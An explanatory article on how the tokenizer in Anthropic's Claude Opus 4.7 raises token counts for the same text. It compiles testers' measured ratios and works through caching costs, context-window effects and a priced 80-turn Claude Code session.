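# Claude Opus 4.7's new tokenizer and its effect on what users pay

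## What Anthropic changed in April 2026 and how Claude is billed

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a large language model, on 16 April 2026 as the successor to Claude Opus 4.6. Customers use it through Anthropic's apps, its coding agent Claude Code, or the API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Anthropic charges API customers by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. It kept the same price per token as for Opus 4.6 but replaced the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The new tokenizer usually splits the same text into more tokens.

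So the list price, in dollars per million tokens, did not change, but the effective price could rise. The effective price is what a customer pays for the same text or finished task, however many tokens that takes.

### Tokens and tokenizers

A language model works on numbers, so text must first be converted. As Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) describes, a server splits the text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with its integer from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "const" might be 1978 and "await" might be 4293. The model takes the resulting row of integers, computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a likely one, adds it to the row and starts again. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the model, so billing by the token roughly tracks the computing that a request uses.

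Tokenizer vocabularies are often built with byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a technique for compressing data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words for translation systems. The procedure starts with single characters, counts all the pairs of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, and joins the most frequent pair into a new piece. It repeats this for as many rounds as the designer chooses. The size of the finished vocabulary is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges. To split a new text, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order they were learned. From the four words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", Sennrich and colleagues learned merges that build "low" and the ending "er", so "lower", which was not in the sample, becomes two tokens.

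A hypothetical tokenizer has "get", "User", "By" and "Email" in its vocabulary. It starts with the 14 characters of the function name getUserByEmail and builds those four pieces with 2, 3, 1 and 4 merges. Each merge turns two pieces into one, so the ten merges leave 4 tokens. If the designer had stopped two merges earlier, before the tokenizer learned to join "Us" to "er" and "Em" to "ail", the name would be split into "get", "Us", "er", "By", "Em" and "ail". That is 6 tokens, so a customer who pays by the token would pay 50% more for the same name.

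Designers have reasons to accept longer token sequences. Sennrich and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a small vocabulary saves a model time and memory, but longer sequences reduce efficiency and make the model carry information over greater distances. Anthropic has explained its own choice only in general terms. On its *Pricing* documentation page, it credits the newer tokenizer with contributing to better performance on a wide range of tasks, but doesn't describe how.

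Anthropic lets anyone count the tokens in a text but does not show where one token ends and the next begins, so outsiders have had to infer how the text is split. The most thorough attempt is *ctok*, an unofficial Python package on PyPI that reproduces Claude's token counts offline. Probing has confirmed 48,813 vocabulary pieces for the models before Opus 4.7 and only 15,283 for Opus 4.7, though either list may be incomplete. In the reconstruction, the word "hello" goes from one token to two. The program covers a text with the fewest known pieces and does not assume that Anthropic used byte-pair encoding. It still matched Anthropic's recorded counts exactly on samples from 22 programming languages not used to build the lists. A much smaller vocabulary would be enough to explain the higher counts.

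The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that, as far as he could tell, Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to change the tokenizer. Anthropic's documentation adds one exception, Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the company had given only to selected organisations. According to the unofficial reconstruction, the models available to ordinary customers had used the same tokenizer from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6. The list prices of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are therefore prices for different units. The conversion factor is the token ratio, which is the number of tokens in a text under Opus 4.7 divided by the number in the same text under Opus 4.6.

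### The billing rule

An API bill is a sum over four kinds of token, each multiplied by its own list price:

bill in dollars = (5 × fresh input + 6.25 × cache writes + 0.50 × cache reads + 25 × output) ÷ 1,000,000

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect on 12 May, lists the same rates for both models.

| Kind of token | What it covers | Opus 4.6, per million | Opus 4.7, per million |
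|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | Text the model processes without storing it | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Cache write | Text the API processes and stores for five minutes | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| Cache read | Stored text the API uses again | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Output | Everything the model writes | $25.00 | $25.00 |

Anthropic bills Claude's reasoning, its tool calls (the structured instructions it uses to open a file or run a test) and its messages to the user as output tokens, all at five times the rate for fresh input.

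The two cache rates exist because a model retains nothing between requests. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, Claude Code therefore resends the whole conversation with every user message, including its standing instructions, the project notes, all earlier messages and every tool result. Prompt caching stores text already sent so that the API can reread it at a discount. The API compares the start of each request with what it has recently processed, and it must reprocess everything from the first difference onward. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that a stored entry lasts five minutes by default and that each use renews it at no extra charge. Writing to the cache costs a quarter more than fresh input, and reading from it costs a tenth as much as fresh input. Storing a text and rereading it once therefore costs 1.35 times the fresh input price, which is cheaper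 than sending it twice without caching, at 2 times that price.

One turn in a coding session might read 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation from the cache, add 2,000 tokens in a new message and tool results, and generate 1,000 tokens of output. The cache read costs 5 cents, the cache write 1.25 cents and the output 2.5 cents, for a total of 8.75 cents. Without caching, the same turn would cost 53.5 cents.

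If a new tokenizer raises each of those counts by 30%, the bill also rises 30%, to about 11.4 cents. If the tokenizer stays the same but the model writes 3,000 tokens instead of 1,000 because it reasons for longer, the bill rises to 13.75 cents. A customer cannot tell from the total alone which of these has happened. Output is about 1% of the tokens in this turn but nearly 30% of the cost.

Each model has a separate cache, so a developer who switches from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 mid-session pays once to have the whole conversation processed again. At these rates, that costs about 62 cents for 100,000 tokens, before counting any extra tokens from the new tokenizer.

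Subscribers to Anthropic's plans pay a flat fee and have usage limits, rather than paying per token. A higher token count makes them reach those limits sooner, so they lose working time, which is harder to put in dollars.

### What Anthropic disclosed at launch

In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed the unchanged prices of $5 and $25 and told customers moving from Opus 4.6 about two changes that affect token usage. The updated tokenizer could turn the same input into "roughly 1.0–1.35×" as many tokens, depending on the type of content. Opus 4.7 also reasons more at higher effort levels, particularly in the later turns of agentic work (work in which the model takes many steps on its own), so it produces more output tokens. Anthropic reported a favourable net effect on an internal coding evaluation and recommended that customers measure the difference on their own traffic.

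The warning reached at least the trade press on the first day. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7, migration advice* (2026) opened by cautioning that the upgrade "may burn more tokens". The announcement did not give a typical figure. A range of 1.0 to 1.35 could mean hardly any increase for most customers, or an increase near the top of the range for nearly all of them. Anthropic's pricing documentation has since given a figure of approximately 30% more tokens for the same text, close to the upper end of the range.

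In the same announcement, Anthropic introduced a new effort level with Opus 4.7, xhigh ("extra high"), and made it the default in Claude Code for all plans, which also affects cost. The effort level controls how much the model reasons, and so how many output tokens it uses, as well as how many files it reads and how much it checks its own work. Opus 4.7 has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Existing Claude Code users who had never chosen a level were to move to xhigh automatically, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026). The API default for Opus 4.7 is still high, according to Anthropic's *Effort* documentation, which tells developers to expect "meaningfully higher token usage" at xhigh than at high.

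A larger bill after 16 April can therefore have three causes, which don't all affect the same customers. The new tokenizer affects every kind of token and every customer, and customers can avoid it only by staying on an older model. Opus 4.7 also tends to reason more at a given effort level, which adds output tokens and then makes later turns larger, because Claude Code normally keeps the reasoning in the conversation and sends it back. This matters most at the higher effort levels; at low and medium, according to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 outperforms Opus 4.6 and sometimes uses fewer tokens. The new default effort level in Claude Code also increases output tokens, but only for people who had left the setting alone, and they can undo it with one command. Counting the tokens in a fixed text isolates the tokenizer's effect, which monthly invoices combine with the other two.

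Invoices have a further problem, which is that Opus 4.6 in Claude Code was not a steady baseline. Users had complained for weeks that it had quietly got worse, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* recounted, and some suspected Anthropic of scaling the model back to save computing. Anthropic denied having moved computing to other projects. A week after the launch it published its own account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and the dates in it matter to anyone comparing costs:

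- In February, Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 at high effort by default. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, partly because some sessions were using too many tokens, and on 7 April it went back to high.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour. The conversation then no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes that this is why some users saw their limits drain faster than expected.
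- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction in Claude Code told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Anthropic withdrew it after finding that it hurt the quality of the code.

A developer who changed no settings and compared March with May would be comparing Opus 4.6 at medium effort with Opus 4.7 at xhigh, two levels up, with the tokenizer's effect on top. The caching bug would make the increase look smaller, because it made part of the old baseline more expensive than it should have been. The first four days of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code probably understate its normal output, because the instruction to be brief was in force. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as less wordy by default than Opus 4.6 in its guidance of 16 April, but as "quite verbose" relative to its predecessor in its account a week later.

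### The report of May 2026

In May 2026 the technology news site The Decoder covered users' rising costs alongside Anthropic's improving finances. *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter on revenue of $10.9 billion, and that its spending on computing was due to fall from 71 cents per dollar of revenue to 56. Under the heading "AI usage is getting pricier, and Anthropic benefits", the article described the tokenizer as a hidden price driver and cited increases of 12 to 47 percent, depending on whether one counts tokens or dollars.

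The Decoder attributed the lower computing cost to Anthropic relying mostly on cheaper chips, through deals with Google and Amazon, and having no large population of free users to support. It did not say that the tokenizer was the cause, with customers paying more for the same text and Anthropic keeping the difference. Extra tokens bring in revenue, but the model has to process them, and each extra output token takes another pass. If computing for the added tokens cost Anthropic as much per dollar of revenue as it did for the others, the ratio of computing cost to revenue would not change. The tokenizer could have improved that ratio only if the added tokens were cheaper to serve, per dollar of revenue, than the ones Anthropic was already selling.

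Three questions remain. The first is how much more customers paid for the same work once the effects of caching, longer reasoning and the new default are included. The second is whether Opus 4.7 did enough with the additional tokens to justify the extra cost. The third is whether the tokenizer contributed to the fall from 71 cents to 56, or whether the two just happened in the same quarter.

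## Token counts on identical text

The tokenizer's contribution to a larger bill is the easiest to measure. Anthropic's free token-counting service takes a text and a model name and returns the number of tokens. A tester submits the same text once for Opus 4.6 and once for Opus 4.7, then calculates the token ratio from the two counts. Neither model generates any output, so effort levels, longer reasoning and caching don't affect the ratio.

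The service counts a whole message, including a fixed frame of extra tokens around the customer's text. In the documentation of *ctok*, the unofficial reconstruction on PyPI, the phrase "hello, world" comes to 10 tokens on models up to Opus 4.6 (3 for the text and 7 for the frame) and 15 on Opus 4.7 (4 for the text and 11 for the frame). The ratio is therefore 1.5 for the whole message and 1.33 for the text alone. A launch-day note on kb.iter.ca (2026) also points to an 11-token frame, since a string of 80,000 letters "x" came to 80,011 tokens. The four additional frame tokens make little difference in a long document, but they can noticeably inflate the ratio for a sentence or two.

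The method is also of little use for estimating output. Opus 4.7 uses the new tokenizer for its replies too, so the token count of an identical reply would grow in the same proportion as that of an identical prompt. But Opus 4.7 doesn't write the same replies as its predecessor, and the counting service can't predict how long they will be.

### What the testers found

The developer Abhishek Ray published the best-known counts on the site Claude Code Camp. Ray tested seven samples of the kind of text Claude Code handles and twelve made to cover different types of content.

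| Batch | Text | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Seven real samples | All seven together (8,254 to 10,937 tokens) | 1.325 |
| | Code diff, the lowest | 1.21 |
| | Instructions file, the highest | 1.445 |
| Twelve constructed samples | Chinese and Japanese, the lowest | 1.01 |
| | English prose | 1.20 |
| | English technical documents, the highest | 1.47 |

A code diff lists the lines that an edit adds and removes. CLAUDE.md, the instructions file, has the highest ratio, and customers pay for it repeatedly because Claude Code resends the project notes it holds. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* based its headline finding on these numbers and on Ray's estimate that an 80-turn session would cost 20 to 30 percent more. The 1.325 figure is one total divided by the other, so longer samples count for more. The seven samples are the right kind of text,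 but they average under 1,200 tokens each, which is little text on which to base a typical figure.

Willison first counted the tokens in the Opus 4.7 system prompt (the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model). The count rose from 5,039 with the old tokenizer to 7,335 with the new one, a ratio of 1.46, and Willison concluded that customers could expect the model to be around 40% more expensive. Ten weeks later, Anthropic released Sonnet 5, a cheaper model that also has the new tokenizer. *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (Willison, 2026) compares token counts for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 with those for Sonnet 4.6, which has the same tokenizer as Opus 4.6, on three translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and one long Python file.

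| Document | Old tokenizer | Opus 4.7 | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, English | 2,356 | 3,347 | 1.42 |
| Declaration, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,753 | 1.33 |
| Declaration, Simplified Chinese | 3,334 | 3,366 | 1.01 |
| Python file, 4,279 lines | 44,014 | 56,118 | 1.28 |

These four documents are public, so anyone can repeat the counts. The Python file is several times longer than all of Ray's real samples combined.

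The widest test, a blog post titled *opus 4.7* (2026), came out a day after the launch and compared the two models on 53 languages and 12 types of data. Token counts rose by 31% for English prose, 22% for source code and 21% for Markdown text. The largest rise, 51%, was for names in camelCase, which joins words together, as in getUserByEmail. Counts did not change for Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese or Korean, or for digits, white space or JSON, a common format for structured data.

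Tokenomics is a free web tool that counts the tokens in a visitor's prompt or conversation under each model. The Decoder found that its average was 37.4% more tokens over 483 submissions. The tool prices only the tokens in the request, at the same rate for both models, so its average rise in cost is also 37.4%. The average reflects what many different people were sending, which no single tester can reproduce. But Tokenomics keeps only anonymous measurements and not the texts, so nobody can check what was submitted. Some submissions may be the tool's own ready-made examples, and people who look for such a tool have probably already noticed a rise. The average is still close to the other measurements. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* reports a similar range, 32% to 45%, but it compares real traffic before and after the switch rather than identical text.

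### Why the figures for English differ

English prose rises by 20% in Ray's constructed sample, by 31% in the 53-language test and by 42% in Willison's copy of the Declaration. *Tokens per word*, a post on the developer site dev.to that compares one passage in seven languages, has a still higher figure. Its 94 English words went from 116 tokens to 177, a ratio of 1.53. (The newer model in that comparison is Opus 4.8, which has the same vocabulary as Opus 4.7 according to the *ctok* documentation.)

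It is unlikely that anyone miscounted, because the new tokenizer does not increase token counts equally for all text. It splits some words that used to be whole and leaves others alone. The word "world" still takes one token, for example, but according to *ctok*, the tokenizer now splits "hello" into "h" and "ello". If every affected token broke in two, the token ratio would be 1 plus the share of old tokens that broke. That share would be one in five in Ray's prose sample and about two in five in the Declaration.

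The ratio for English therefore depends on the kind of text. The most common words are the most likely to have kept their own token, and "the" is still one token. Longer words that were common enough for the old vocabulary but not the new one would split. A plain story has few of these words, while a legal declaration or a software manual has many. This would explain why Ray's technical documents have a ratio of 1.47 and Ray's ordinary prose has a ratio of 1.20, even though the same person counted both.

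Sample length is a weaker explanation. The larger frame on Opus 4.7 raises the ratio for a short text, so it cannot explain Ray's low figure. Frame size also doesn't explain the high figure in *Tokens per word*, because the frame on Opus 4.8 is one token smaller than the old one. Without the frames, that passage goes from 109 tokens to 171, a ratio of 1.57. A passage of 94 words can easily have a ratio far from the average because of its subject.

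Much of what businesses send to a model resembles documentation, instructions and contracts more than plain storytelling, so the figures above 1.3 are probably a better guide for businesses than 1.20.

Code does not consistently gain more tokens than prose, although The Decoder's summary of Ray's comparison is that code "takes a bigger hit." Code rose less than prose in the 53-language test, and the Python file rose less than the English Declaration in Willison's table. Even among Ray's real samples, the code diff had the lowest ratio. The increase for code depends on what a file contains, because indentation and digits take as many tokens as before, while names made of several English words take many more. Ray's result may be due more to a piece of prose that was unusually easy to tokenize than to the code.

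### Anthropic's stated range

Anthropic said at launch that the new tokenizer would produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as the old one for the same text. Tests support the lower limit of that range. Testers found several kinds of text whose token counts hardly changed, and none whose counts fell meaningfully.

The upper end of Anthropic's range is too low. Willison's English Declaration (1.42), Ray's instructions file (1.445), the system prompt (1.46), Ray's technical documents (1.47) and the camelCase names (1.51) all exceed it. The Tokenomics average does too, so the typical submission there may also have been above the range. Python and Spanish fall within it, and so do Ray's seven Claude Code samples taken together, though only just.

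Anthropic wrote "roughly", and its range can be read as covering averages for broad types of content, not every individual text. No such range could hold for every string. For example, the old tokenizer grouped the letter "x" in fours, according to the note on kb.iter.ca, so a long run of that letter now costs four times as much. Customers don't need a warning about that case, but exceeding the range matters more for instructions and technical English, which are among the most common things developers send to Claude. A customer who had budgeted for the full 35% would still have been about 9% short on Ray's technical documents.

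Anthropic's pricing documentation later gave a figure of about 30%, which is a better summary. That figure is close to the results for Python and mixed Claude Code text, but lower than the results for most of the English samples.

### Images, PDFs and other scripts

Willison also sent the counting service a large screenshot, 3,456 by 2,234 pixels, and the count rose from 1,578 tokens to 4,744, or 3.01 times as many. This increase has a different cause from the increase for text. Opus 4.7 accepts images of up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge, about 3.75 megapixels in all, which is more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models accepted. The screenshot has 7.7 megapixels and exceeds both the old and new limits, so each model presumably worked from a reduced copy, and the copy for Opus 4.7 had about three times as many pixels.

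Willison checked this with an image of 682 by 318 pixels, small enough for either model. It took 310 tokens on Opus 4.6 and 314 on Opus 4.7. The two message frames also differ by 4 tokens, so the image itself apparently used the same number on both models. Customers who don't need the finer detail should be able to avoid the extra cost by shrinking large images before sending them, but there is no similar remedy for text.

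Willison also tried a text-heavy 30-page PDF, whose token count rose only from 56,482 to 60,934, a ratio of 1.08. Willison did not explain the small increase. The old count is nearly 1,900 tokens a page, which is a lot for the words alone, so a large part of it is probably for pictures of the pages, which the new tokenizer would not affect. If the count for the words rose by 40%, the words would make up only about 11,000 of the original tokens. Customers who mostly send PDFs may therefore see a much smaller increase than customers who paste in the same words as plain text.

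The second misreading concerns languages in other scripts. Tokenizers commonly need more tokens for the same content in languages other than English, a difference called a language tax. *opus 4.7* describes a hope that the new tokenizer would lower this tax, and the tax did fall if measured only by the gap between languages. The Chinese Declaration took 42% more tokens than the English one under the old tokenizer, and the two are within 1% of each other under the new one.

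The Chinese count rose slightly, from 3,334 to 3,366, and the gap closed because English went up by almost a thousand tokens. The Chinese and Japanese passages in *Tokens per word* each came out one token lower on the newer model, which is the difference between the two frames there, so the text itself used the same number of tokens as before. Customers therefore pay the same as before for Japanese text but more for English. Spanish, French, German and Portuguese, which share the Latin alphabet with English, also rose, by 28% to 39% in the same comparison.

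### What the counts suggest about the vocabulary

Given this pattern, Anthropic seems to have dropped many of the longer pieces from the vocabulary, mostly English words and the word-like parts of code, and kept the short ones. *opus 4.7* took this view a day after the release because none of the 53 languages and 12 data types it tested needed fewer tokens than before. If Anthropic had moved vocabulary space from English to other languages, some of those languages should have needed fewer tokens.

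A tester can use the counting service to look for pieces missing from the new vocabulary. The developer mnm matin published scripts for this in April 2026. They put a known character in front of a short string and request the token count under both models, so that the frame and the known character can be subtracted. If the string costs one token on both models, both vocabularies contain it. If it costs one token on Opus 4.6 and two or more on Opus 4.7, the new vocabulary no longer contains it. If it costs the same several tokens on both, the old vocabulary had no single token for it either, and the old tokenizer was probably splitting it into single characters or bytes.

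The last case would explain why token counts for Chinese, Arabic and Hindi did not change. If the old vocabulary had few long pieces for those scripts, Anthropic could have cut long pieces everywhere with little effect on those counts. In a small example from the note on kb.iter.ca, the token for "xxxx" is gone but the one for "cc" remains, so Anthropic cut selectively rather than switching to single letters.

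The *ctok* project ran this kind of search on a large scale, and its list for Opus 4.7 is less than a third as long as its list for the older models. *ctok* looks for the fewest pieces on its list that make up a text, so its count would sometimes be too high if the list lacked a real piece and too low if it included one that doesn't exist. According to the documentation on PyPI, the count has never been too low for Opus 4.7 in 2,328,425 texts. It also matched Anthropic's count exactly on all 962,054 texts of a collection in 350 languages.

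That second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the project used the same collection to find the pieces. A fairer test uses material the project had set aside. *ctok* made no errors on the 22 programming-language samples or on 250 documents from Rosetta Code, a site that shows the same tasks solved in many programming languages. Both sets come from programming, so the evidence for ordinary prose is a little weaker.

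Willison's counts provide some outside support. According to the *ctok* documentation, Sonnet 5 has the same vocabulary as Opus 4.7 but a frame of 6 tokens instead of 11, so any text should have about 5 fewer tokens on Sonnet 5. Willison's four documents had 6, 6, 6 and 5 fewer, even though one of them is 56,000 tokens long.

However, token counts cannot prove what the vocabulary is. A word that counts as two tokens might split in several places, and *ctok* chooses one by its own rule. If a piece of text goes from one token to two, it may have been removed from the vocabulary. Alternatively, the tokenizer may now rewrite the text before splitting it, for example by marking capitals or the edges of words differently, so that a piece still in the vocabulary no longer matches. The *ctok* documentation lists a test string for nearly every piece to show that the piece counts as one token, but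 notes that this does not establish how Anthropic rewrites text before splitting it.

Researchers who need more than a total token count have had to leave Claude out. *The African Language Tax* (2026), a study of what tokenizers cost speakers of African languages, excluded Claude and Google's Gemini from its main comparison. It argued that a bare count is a different kind of measurement from one made with a tokenizer researchers can inspect, and that independent auditing is impossible without the vocabulary. robkop's *Actual Claude Tokenizer* (2026) offered a tool that may get around this. It is meant to show the real token boundaries under both Opus models, at a cost that grows with the square of the text's length. The developer expected Anthropic to block the method eventually, as had happened to earlier ones.

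Why Anthropic would want a smaller vocabulary is even more speculative. *opus 4.7* suggests that Anthropic may have needed room in the vocabulary for images and sound, citing the threefold rise in tokens for images. Willison's small image weakens that evidence, since the rise came from resolution, not the tokenizer. *opus 4.7* also suggests that a smaller vocabulary makes the model's weights more efficient, which would save memory and time in the way Sennrich and colleagues describe. That is plausible, but token counts cannot distinguish it from Anthropic's own explanation of better performance.

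### How much text fits in the context window

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, so when the same text takes more tokens, less of it fits. The share that still fits is 1 divided by the token ratio, so if text takes 32.5% more tokens, the window holds 24.5% less of it. The last column of the table shows how much text now fits in a 200,000-token window, measured in the old tokenizer's tokens.

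| Text | Token ratio | Share of the old text that fits | Old tokens that fill 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, Chinese | 1.01 | 99% | 198,000 |
| Code diff | 1.21 | 83% | 165,000 |
| Python file | 1.28 | 78% | 157,000 |
| Ray's seven real samples | 1.325 | 75% | 151,000 |
| Declaration, English | 1.42 | 70% | 141,000 |
| English technical documents | 1.47 | 68% | 136,000 |

For a window of a million tokens, the last column is five times as large and the percentages are the same.

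*opus 4.7* estimated that the window would hold 20% less English than before, and that English text which used to take 200,000 tokens would now take about 240,000. Both estimates are too low given its own measurement of 31% more tokens. At that rate, the text would take 262,000 tokens and the window would hold 24% less English.

Large images fill the context window faster than any text. By Willison's counts, 200,000 tokens could hold 126 full-size screenshots on Opus 4.6 but only 42 on Opus 4.7. More fit if the user shrinks them.

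The loss matters most in long Claude Code sessions, where the conversation is resent repeatedly and keeps growing. If the text resembles Ray's seven samples, a session fills the same context window with about three quarters as much material as before. The window would fill even sooner if Opus 4.7 added longer reasoning to the conversation.

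## Calculating the bill for a coding session

Most of the text in a long Claude Code session comes from the cache at a discount, so a developer might expect caching to absorb most of the tokenizer's effect. Caching does reduce the extra cost in dollars, but it leaves the percentage unchanged. If every token count in the billing formula grows by the same ratio r, so does every term in the sum:

new bill = price 1 × (r × count 1) + price 2 × (r × count 2) + … = r × old bill

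The cache discount is one of the prices, so it has no effect on r. For the single turn priced earlier, a 30% rise in every token count adds 2.6 cents with caching and 16 cents without, a 30% increase in both cases.

If the counts of some kinds of token grow more than others, the new bill is the old bill multiplied by a weighted average of the growth ratios, with each kind weighted by its share of the old bill. This average always lies between the lowest and highest ratios.

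If a bill rises by less than the token ratio, something besides the tokenizer must also have changed. OpenRouter found such increases, of 12% to 27%, for most of its traffic. The model may have written shorter answers, the customer may have sent more text of a kind that the new tokenizer hardly affects, or more of the text may have come from the cache. The minimum prompt length for caching is currently 2,048 tokens on Opus 4.7 and 4,096 on Opus 4.6. A 3,000-token prompt is too short to cache on Opus 4.6 and costs 1.5 cents every time. The same text might take 3,975 tokens on Opus 4.7, but each reuse from the cache costs only 0.2 cents. That saving matters to a business that sends the same short instructions thousands of times, but not in Claude Code, where conversations soon pass both minimums.

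### Ray's 80-turn session

Abhishek Ray, who counted the tokens in the Claude Code samples, also priced a hypothetical session of 80 turns. The session starts with 6,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions. On each turn the user sends 500 tokens and the model writes 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000 tokens a turn and reaches 160,000 by the end. On an average turn, the model rereads about 86,000 tokens from the cache.

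| Part of the bill | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First turn, written to the cache | 8,000 tokens, $0.05 | 10,000 tokens, $0.06 |
| Cache reads on the other 79 turns | 86,000 a turn, $3.40 | 115,000 a turn, $4.54 |
| New messages on those turns | 500 a turn, $0.20 | 660 a turn, $0.26 |
| Output on all 80 turns | 1,500 a turn, $3.00 | 1,500 to 1,950 a turn, $3.00 to $3.90 |
| Total | $6.65 | $7.86 to $8.76 |

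The increase is 18% to 32%, which Ray rounded to 20% to 30%. Cache reads make up half of the Opus 4.6 bill despite their discount, because the model rereads 6.8 million tokens over the session and writes only 120,000.

Ray's low figure is too low because it assumes that Opus 4.7 still writes 1,500 tokens a turn. The new tokenizer applies to the model's replies as well, so those 1,500 tokens would hold about a quarter less text than before. At Ray's ratio of 1.325, the same reply would take about 1,990 tokens. Output would then cost $3.98 and the whole session about $8.84, 33% more than on Opus 4.6. Ray allowed for up to 30% more output in case the new default effort level led to longer reasoning, but the tokenizer alone would add slightly more than that.

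Ray also left out most of the cost of writing to the cache. As a conversation grows, Anthropic charges on each request for reading the older text from the cache and for writing the last reply and the new message to it. Ray priced the new message at the fresh input rate and left out the charge for storing the reply. Writing 2,000 tokens to the cache on each of 79 turns costs 99 cents on Opus 4.6, but Ray counted 20 cents. The same text costs $1.31 on Opus 4.7, but Ray counted 26 cents.

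With both corrections, the session costs $7.44 on Opus 4.6 and $9.89 on Opus 4.7. Including the missing cache writes adds about 12% to each bill and widens the gap from $2.19 to $2.45, but Opus 4.7 still costs 33% more. This matches the equal-scaling rule, apart from some rounding in Ray's figures.

### If the model writes more or less

The 33% is the effect of the tokenizer alone, assuming the same messages and replies. Real conversations change with a new model, and small differences in reply length have a large effect on the bill.

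One reason is that customers pay for a reply more than once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, reasoning counts as output when the model generates it and, on recent Opus models, as input on later turns. If Opus 4.7 writes 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning on turn 40 of Ray's session, they cost 2.5 cents as output, 0.6 cents to store on the next turn and about 2 cents to reread over the 39 turns after that. The total is about twice the list price for output. The same reasoning on the last turn would cost only 2.5 cents.

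The table applies this to the whole corrected session. It compares the replies, including reasoning, by how much text they contain, before accounting for the tokenizer's effect.

| Replies on Opus 4.7 | Session cost | Increase over $7.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% shorter | $7.48 | 1% |
| 20% shorter | $8.28 | 11% |
| Same length | $9.89 | 33% |
| 30% longer | $12.29 | 65% |

So the model would have to write about 30% less to cancel out the new tokenizer. Reply length probably matters less than Ray's session suggests, because the session's history contains only messages and replies, while Claude Code also keeps the files it has read. Anthropic's *Models, usage, and limits in Claude Code* gives the example of a debugging session that sends twenty files and fifteen diffs with every message. The larger the share of files in the history, the closer the increase stays to the token ratio, however much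 the model writes.

Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect Opus 4.7 to give shorter answers to simple questions and make fewer tool calls, which lowers the bill, but also to reason more after each user message, which raises it. A tool call is expensive late in a session because Claude Code has to send the result back with the whole conversation. Halfway through Ray's session, avoiding one call would save nearly 6 cents in cache reads on Opus 4.7, about the cost of 2,300 output tokens. Whether the savings exceed the cost of the extra reasoning depends on the task and on how people work with the model, so finding out requires records of actual use.

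### Switching in the middle of a session

Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 don't share a cache, so a developer who switches to Opus 4.7 halfway through Ray's session has to pay to store the conversation again. The new tokenizer also turns the conversation's 86,000 tokens into about 114,000. Writing these to the cache costs 71 cents, while staying on Opus 4.6 and rereading the original 86,000 would have cost 4 cents. That turn costs about eight times as much as the one before it, which could give the developer an unfairly bad first impression of the new model, but the next turn's cost is back to normal. Waiting for a new session to switch avoids this charge, because the first request of any session has to fill the cache anyway.

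Changing the effort level has the same effect on Opus 4.7, because Anthropic also keeps a separate cache for each effort level on most models. The exceptions are all newer than Opus 4.7. A developer who drops from xhigh to high halfway through the session therefore pays about 66 cents extra on that turn. To recover that over the remaining 40 turns, the lower setting would have to save roughly 650 output tokens a turn, or slightly fewer because shorter replies also make later turns cheaper. That is about a third of what the model writes per turn in Ray's session. Anthropic's caching documentation recommends picking the model and effort level at the start, which is better advice than its launch-day suggestion that users could toggle between effort levels during a task to manage token usage.

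A pause can be just as expensive. The cache's default five-minute lifetime begins when a request starts, so if the model takes four minutes to answer, the user has about one minute to respond before the cache expires. Longer reasoning makes expiry more likely, and token ratios don't include that cost. This cost mainly affects developers who pay by the token. For subscribers within their included usage, Anthropic keeps the main conversation in the cache for an hour.

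### Reaching the length limit sooner

By the last turn, Ray's session holds about 166,000 tokens on Opus 4.6 and 220,000 on Opus 4.7. Passing 200,000 tokens does not trigger a higher rate, because Anthropic charges standard pricing across the full context window. It introduced this pricing in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* and applies it to Opus 4.7 too.

Cached text costs less to reread, but it still takes up room in the context window. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the session would fit on Opus 4.6 but would run out of room at about turn 72 on Opus 4.7. Both models can use a million tokens in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, although users of Opus 4.6 have to select the long-context version. At Ray's pace, a million tokens would last about 497 turns on Opus 4.6 and 375 on Opus 4.7.

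Claude Code normally compacts a conversation before it reaches the limit, replacing the history with a summary. The model has to reread the history to write the summary. For 200,000 tokens, that costs 10 cents if the history is still in the cache and about a dollar if it has expired, plus the cost of the summary's output tokens.

Compaction is also an exception to the equal-scaling rule, because developers can set it to happen at a fixed number of tokens. Suppose a very long session compacts at 200,000 tokens and restarts from about 10,000. The model then rereads about 105,000 tokens on an average turn under either tokenizer, so the cost of cache reads hardly changes. Only the new text and the output grow by the full ratio. With Ray's message lengths, the cost of an average turn rises 17%, from about 10.3 cents to 12 cents. The increase is slightly larger if it includes the cost of the summaries,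 which come every 70 turns instead of every 95.

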